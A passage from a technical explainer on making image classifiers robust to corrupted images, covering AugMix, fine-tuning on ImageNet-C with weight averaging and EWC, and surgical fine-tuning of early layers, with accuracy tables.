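Suppose a model gives "lemon" a probability of 0.9 and "orange" 0.1 for a clean photograph, but 0.5 each for an altered copy. The average prediction is 0.7 for "lemon" and 0.3 for "orange", and the divergence is 0.10. It would be zero if the two predictions agreed. Liu and colleagues' method compares embeddings instead of predictions, and needs its second term to prevent collapse. In AugMix, the labels prevent collapse, because a model that predicted the same class for every image would have a high cross-entropy.

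AugMix leaves out operations that overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions, according to *AugMax* (2021), which extends it. An ImageNet-C improvement from AugMix is therefore better evidence of general robustness than one from a recipe that includes brightness and contrast changes. But the original AugMix tests came more than a year before CLIP, so they do not show how much AugMix would help a CLIP encoder.

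### Does training on some corruptions help with others?

In experiments with ResNet-50 in 2020, training on one corruption rarely helped with others. *AugMix* offers the explanation that networks tend to memorise the particular alterations they see. Training on JPEG compression alone is therefore unlikely to protect a model against blur.

ImageNet-RIB includes runs that fine-tune on all of ImageNet-C's corruptions at once. Hwang and colleagues report that this improves accuracy on the benchmark's other synthetic datasets, ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing. But those datasets use the same ImageNet validation photographs as ImageNet-C. The detailed results for a supervised ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet alone with AugReg, show how much this matters (accuracy in %):

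| Test set | Before | Plain fine-tuning | WiSE-FT | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (the training data) | 56.0 | 100.0 | 88.8 | 67.7 |
| Clean originals of ImageNet-C | 79.2 | 99.8 | 93.4 | 80.1 |
| ImageNet-Cartoon | 66.2 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 66.8 |
| ImageNet-Drawing | 39.1 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 50.0 |
| Five natural shifts | 36.1 | 33.0 | 38.3 | 39.8 |

Plain fine-tuning improves robustness by 5.9 points across the seven other datasets, but the whole gain comes from cartoon and drawing versions of photographs the model had trained on. On the five natural shifts, which use other photographs, it loses 3.1 points. Even on ImageNetV2, accuracy falls from 66.4% to 61.1%.

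When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the clean originals, accuracy rose by only 4.9 points on ImageNet-Cartoon and 1.9 on ImageNet-Drawing, so familiarity with the photographs does not by itself explain the larger gains from the altered images. But ImageNet-C contains 75 altered copies of each photograph, so the model may learn to recognise those particular photographs however they look, which would help little with a blurred photograph it has never seen.

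The results with EWC, which penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier training, are more encouraging. The model's accuracy on the clean originals rose by only 0.9 points, so it seems to have memorised few of them. Its accuracy on the corrupted copies still rose by 11.7 points, which suggests it learned something about the corruptions. It also gained 3.7 points on the natural shifts, more than WiSE-FT did. WiSE-FT has the higher robustness improvement (+6.5 against +4.3) because of the shared photographs.

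Even the EWC result doesn't show transfer between corruptions, because the model was trained on all 15 types. A better test would be to leave some corruptions out of fine-tuning, then apply them to ImageNetV2 photographs.

### Combining corrupted training images with weight averaging

Hwang and colleagues also tested the combination directly, by fine-tuning CLIP models on ImageNet-C and then averaging the weights. The table gives results for ViT-B/16 models that had already trained on ImageNet. The first column shows the OpenAI model's accuracy on the corrupted training images, which starts at 62.6%. The other two show the average change on the seven other datasets, in percentage points.

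| Method | OpenAI, accuracy on ImageNet-C | OpenAI, other datasets | LAION-2B, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 100% | −15.3 | −12.9 |
| LP-FT | 100% | −13.3 | −14.6 |
| LwF | 100% | −7.9 | −9.9 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | about 94% | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| Model soup | about 93% | −2.7 | −2.7 |
| Linear probe | about 92% | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| EWC | about 77% | −0.8 | −1.7 |

Averaging therefore also works with corrupted training images. An equal mix removes well over half the damage to the other datasets and loses only about 6 points on ImageNet-C. The model soup, which averages the starting model with the plain, LwF and EWC versions, does even better. EWC loses the least on the other datasets but also learns the corrupted images least well.

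The averages again understate the harm to new photographs. The LAION-2B model's average loss after plain fine-tuning would be 19.5 points without its large gain on ImageNet-Drawing.

The losses might be much smaller with a better optimizer. All these runs used SGD, and switching to AdamW at a low learning rate cut both models' average loss over all eight fine-tuning sets from about 38 points to less than 6. That average combines corrupted images with sketches, cartoons and photographs, so it is unclear how much of the loss after training on ImageNet-C would remain.

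### Updating only the early layers

If the fine-tuning images have the same corruption as the test images, updating only the first part of the network can work better than updating all of it. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022), Lee, Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-26 on clean CIFAR-10 images and then fine-tuned it on a small labelled set, such as 1,000 images with one type of corruption. Updating only the first block of layers gave almost 3% higher accuracy on new corrupted images than updating the whole network. It helped even with one labelled image per class, and its advantage shrank as the number of images grew.

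A corruption changes the pixels but not the relation between objects and labels, so only the layers that process pixels should need to change. For example, suppose a small network has one feature, max(0, bx), and a head that multiplies the feature by v. With b = 1 and v = 2, an input of 3 gives an output of 6. If a corruption reverses the sign of every input, like a photographic negative, the input becomes −3 and the feature becomes 0, so the output is 0 whatever the value of v. Changing b to −1 restores the output of 6 without changing v.

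Lee and colleagues prove for two-layer networks that updating only the first layer can remove an error of this kind when updating only the last layer cannot. They also describe a setting with few training images where updating everything does worse than updating the first layer. In that setting, the head adapts to the new images and then fits other inputs badly, much as in feature distortion.

One study tested CLIP ViT-B/16 on two natural distribution shifts, using a small amount of labelled data from the new distribution. The Camelyon17 dataset contains tumour slides from different hospitals, and differences in lighting make the shift somewhat like a corruption.

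| Layers updated | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 35.5 |
| All | 92.3 | 38.9 |
| Embedding layer only | 95.6 | 36.0 |
| First three blocks | 92.5 | 39.8 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 44.9 |
| Last layer only | 90.1 | 36.9 |

Updating the embedding layer, which turns image patches into vectors, worked best on the slides. Updating the last three blocks worked best on FMoW's satellite images, where the shapes and spacing of buildings change.

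The result for the slides is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' finding that freezing the same layer helps CLIP when fine-tuning with SGD. An early layer can learn to correct for a corruption only if the training images contain it. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on images from the new hospital, whereas Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned only on images from the reference distribution, so their model had no examples of the shift it would face.

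The main drawback is that the method needs labelled images with the right corruption, which a user may not have. Lee and colleagues also tried a version without labels, based on an existing method called MEMO, which makes several altered copies of each test image and updates the model so that its average prediction across them becomes more confident. A ResNet-50 started at 46.5% accuracy on ImageNet-C. When the model kept its updates from one test image to the next, updating only the first block raised accuracy to 49.0%, while updating every layer reduced it to 1.8%. When the model was reset after each image, updating every layer gave 47.8%.
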